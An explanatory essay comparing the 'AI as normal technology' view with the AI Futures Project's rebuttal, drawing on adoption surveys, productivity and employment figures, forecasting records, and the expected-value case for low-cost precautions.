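The 20% in these examples is a base rate, and a base rate requires a reference class. People who disagree about AI often disagree about this choice. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI belongs with electricity and other general-purpose technologies. Their case has four premises:

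1. AI brings benefits and harms when people use it, not when a laboratory develops it.
2. Between the laboratory and the economy there are four stages. Developers improve the models, companies build products on them, individuals start using the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt.
3. Adaptation takes decades, because it depends on people and institutions. Factory owners needed about 40 years to reorganise production around electric motors.
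4. Better AI cannot remove most of these limits. A new medicine needs clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients, no matter how quickly somebody designs it.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) concludes that AI's effects will be gradual even if its abilities improve quickly. It therefore warns people not to adopt this view merely because a new model, GPT-5, disappointed them. A breakthrough would not count against the view either, so the view is hard to test against news about models. But the guide says the view would be more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happened, with AI building better AI over and over.

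Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI's eventual effects to those of the industrial revolution, but they doubt that these effects will arrive quickly. Narayanan restated the case in a 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, saying that AI self-improvement might be achievable in a laboratory but would not immediately put people out of work.

### The case that it will not

The AI Futures Project replied to the essay in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Its argument also has several parts:

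1. AI needs little installation. People reach it through phones and computers they already own, and many use it at work without their employer's approval.
2. The most eager users set the pace, so the caution of hospitals and courts matters less than it seems.
3. AI companies can apply their own models to AI research at once, with few regulators in the way.
4. If this research produces far more capable AI, that AI can help remove the remaining obstacles, including bureaucratic ones.

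An electric motor could not design a better motor or work out how to rearrange a factory. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on LessWrong, makes a related objection to the choice of reference class. Gradual first effects would not show that AI is the same sort of thing as earlier technologies, because something quite different could also start slowly.

The two sides read evidence about doctors' use of AI very differently. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Both figures could be accurate, because "clinical decisions" covers much more than second opinions. The second figure better measures how much doctors rely on AI for the hardest part of their work.

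### Adoption so far

Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concludes that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history, and notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Narayanan and Kapoor think that milestone shows very little. Charts usually compare ChatGPT with social networks, which are of little use until others join, or with services that were invitation-only at first. Two months is also too short for anyone to reorganise their work, and a year later ChatGPT had apparently grown only to about 200 million users.

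A fairer comparison is how many people use each technology in their jobs. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) align American surveys by the number of years since the first usable product. They count from 1977 for the personal computer, from 1995 for the internet, and from 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, for generative AI.

| Technology | Workers using it for their job | Years since first usable product |
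|---|---|---|
| Computer | 25% (1984) | 7 |
| Computer | 46% (1993) | 16 |
| Internet | 42% (2001) | 6 |
| Generative AI | 45% (2026) | 7 |

By this measure, generative AI is spreading much faster than the computer did and about as fast as the internet. The starting date is debatable, since hardly anyone used GPT-2 at work, but generative AI is still faster than the computer counting from the first mass-market version of each. The computer took 12 years from the IBM PC to reach 46%, while generative AI took about three and a half years from ChatGPT to reach 45%.

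These figures count anyone who uses AI at all. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) reports that 62% of Americans used AI at work or at home in May 2026, but only about a quarter of those users, or roughly 15% of the population, said they used it every day. Business adoption was lower, at 24% of American employers in October 2026, according to Esposito and Zhang.

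Time spent may be a better measure than the number of users. Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay cited a 2024 estimate that generative AI assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of work hours, which would raise labour productivity by 0.125–0.875% if AI saved a quarter of those hours. The AI Futures Project answers that hours are a poor guide to importance, because an official could get a national tariff policy from a chatbot in one sitting. This is true of a few powerful users, but productivity rises across the economy only if many people save a lot of time.

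### Productivity and jobs

Output per hour in American business rose 2.1% between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). That matches the average since late 2019, so there is no sign yet of an acceleration. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports a higher figure because it uses an annual rate for a single quarter, in which output per hour rose about 0.9%. The official release includes no explanation for the increase, and quarterly figures vary a lot.

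*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that people who expect slow adoption of AI cite weak productivity growth as support, while people who expect rapid change reply that electricity also took decades to raise productivity. The second group also argues that today's figures are weak evidence about a future AI able to solve its own adoption problems. If both groups expect weak growth at this stage, observing it should hardly change anyone's mind.

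Esposito and Zhang found the same difficulty with jobs. In their model of the economy, AI becomes 50% more efficient and starting new projects becomes easier. If the efficiency gain arrives all at once and existing businesses take time to expand, paid hours immediately fall 4.6%. If the gain spreads over seven years, roughly the observed pace of adoption, the largest fall is only 0.23%, which employment statistics could not distinguish from no effect. Data through early 2026 show no greater job losses in industries more exposed to AI. This rules out the sudden version but is equally consistent with the gradual one and with no effect.

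Esposito and Zhang cite one study that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, and a tracker that put the gap at 20% by August 2026. They also cite studies that found 10–20% more new firms in industries where AI can help founders most. Older technologies also destroyed some work and created new businesses, so neither finding settles the choice of reference class.

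### AI's pace, and its part in AI research

The strongest evidence that AI differs from electricity is how fast it is improving. By METR's measure, the length of task that AI can complete doubled nearly five times in 20 months. But the tasks were mostly in software, and when Narayanan's team tested models released over about two years, accuracy had risen sharply while reliability had risen only five or ten percentage points.

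An AI system with 70% accuracy might complete the same 70% of tasks every time. In that case, a firm can give it those tasks and have people do the rest. Or it might have a 30% chance of failing on any task, and then someone has to check all its work. Narayanan says none of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between these two cases.

Evidence that AI is speeding up its own development is weaker than the *AI 2027* scenario requires. When its authors compared the scenario with events, they put AI's boost to AI research at only about 17% of what they had predicted for that point. They missed by more here than on overall progress, and this is the part of their argument that matters most. Epoch AI's finding in November 2026 that no model met its standard for research staff on any task also suggests that the boost is small. Still, it could grow quickly if each improvement in AI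 speeds up the next.

In their joint statement in *Asterisk*, the two sides agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI arriving within a decade would not be normal at all. Their remaining dispute is therefore largely about whether strong AGI is feasible and when it could arrive. *AI 2027* argues that companies can reach it by automating research. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would take a long period of learning from use in the real world, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

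Both sides expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently, a forecast that already looks too cautious. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution and the algorithm from Khanna and his colleagues, both largely AI's work, appeared in 2026. It is debatable whether mathematics counts as science and whether the work was fully independent. But agreement between two opposed camps on a date does little to rule out a shared mistake.

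Electricity, computers and the internet seem the right reference class for the AI that people use today, if we allow for faster adoption. They are a poor guide to a system that could do AI research without people, because none of them could do anything similar. Someone unsure which kind of AI to expect can weight both possibilities. If, for illustration, the chance of a transformed economy within ten years is 5% for AI that resembles past technologies and 50% for AI that does its own research, then weights of 70% and 30% give a combined estimate of 18.5%. About four-fifths of that figure comes from the less likely possibility, so an argument about which reference class applies can matter more than any number of historical cases.

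### The argument from high stakes

After studying forecasts by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, Karnofsky thinks forecasts of transformative AI would be good enough to take seriously the idea that AI could make this the most important century in history, even if they were no better than Asimov's or as poor as Heinlein's. He expects them to be better, because the forecasters have surveyed hundreds of researchers, spent thousands of hours on the arguments, and practised putting probabilities on their beliefs.

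One reader replied that these claims about AI are far more dramatic than nearly anything the three writers predicted. This objection is serious, because a 40% hit rate on predictions about telephone screens and satellites can't simply be applied to the claim that machines will take over scientific research. Another reader suspected that long, careful reports might be less accurate than casual guesses because the people writing them want to look respectable. There is little evidence for that, but effort hasn't guaranteed accuracy about AI either, since both the experts and the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament badly underestimated AI progress.

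High stakes also don't make a forecast more probable. In 1981 O'Neill could have cited high stakes for his space colonies, which would have mattered enormously if they had been close. But high stakes do lower the probability at which acting is worthwhile. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI disaster that would do 1,000 units of damage, and a programme would prevent 5% of that damage. Its expected benefit is 0.1 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 5 units, so the programme is worth having if it costs 1 unit but not if it costs 10.

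Karnofsky's argument therefore justifies attention, which takes little effort, and precautions that impose little burden. People with very different forecasts support some of these precautions. The joint statement supports independent audits of leading AI developers, protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government. Justifying more burdensome measures requires a better estimate of the probability and evidence that the measures would work.

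### Judging a claim about AI

Claims that AI will never do something deserve the most suspicion. Skeptics of past technologies did worst on these, and lists of what language models can't do have held up poorly. Such claims are stronger when the obstacle lies in the problem itself rather than in today's models. Narayanan gives a good example when he says that no AI will forecast the weather precisely a year ahead, because tiny errors in measuring today's weather grow until they make the forecast useless. He is less convincing when he says that a surprising number of other tasks are similar. In July 2026 he also thought language models were "nowhere close" to the surprising connections behind great discoveries, though he called his explanations hypotheses. A forecaster who finds no limit in the problem itself should avoid putting the probability that AI will succeed near zero.

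The first question about a predicted date is whether it rests on a measured trend that someone has checked, like Moore's, or on an impression of rapid progress. Whether a forecast is likely to be too early or too late also depends on the subject. Recent forecasts of AI's performance in mathematics and on written tests mostly predicted it too late, while forecasts about driverless cars and household robots mostly predicted them too soon. It would be a mistake to add ten years to every date just because Simon and Newell were wrong by decades.

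The number of people who have tried a product is weak evidence for a forecast of uptake. Better evidence is how often they use it, what they use it for, and whether they would pay its full cost. Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after ChatGPT first gave its users access to models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on a given day.

Forecasts of AI's effects on jobs, growth or politics deserve wide margins of error, even when they come from people who understand the technology. Narayanan recalls that about ten years ago the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton expected radiologists to be nearly extinct within five years. AI can now read scans, but the number of radiologists has grown, and the journalist Derek Thompson notes that their wages are rising too. Part of the reason is that demand for scans rises as they get cheaper. Skeptics can make the opposite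 mistake of assuming that an effect that hasn't appeared yet never will. It helps to look at the outcomes on which rival forecasts differ soonest. Esposito and Zhang expect any loss of work to show up in the hiring of newcomers to occupations exposed to AI before it shows up in the payroll totals of whole industries.
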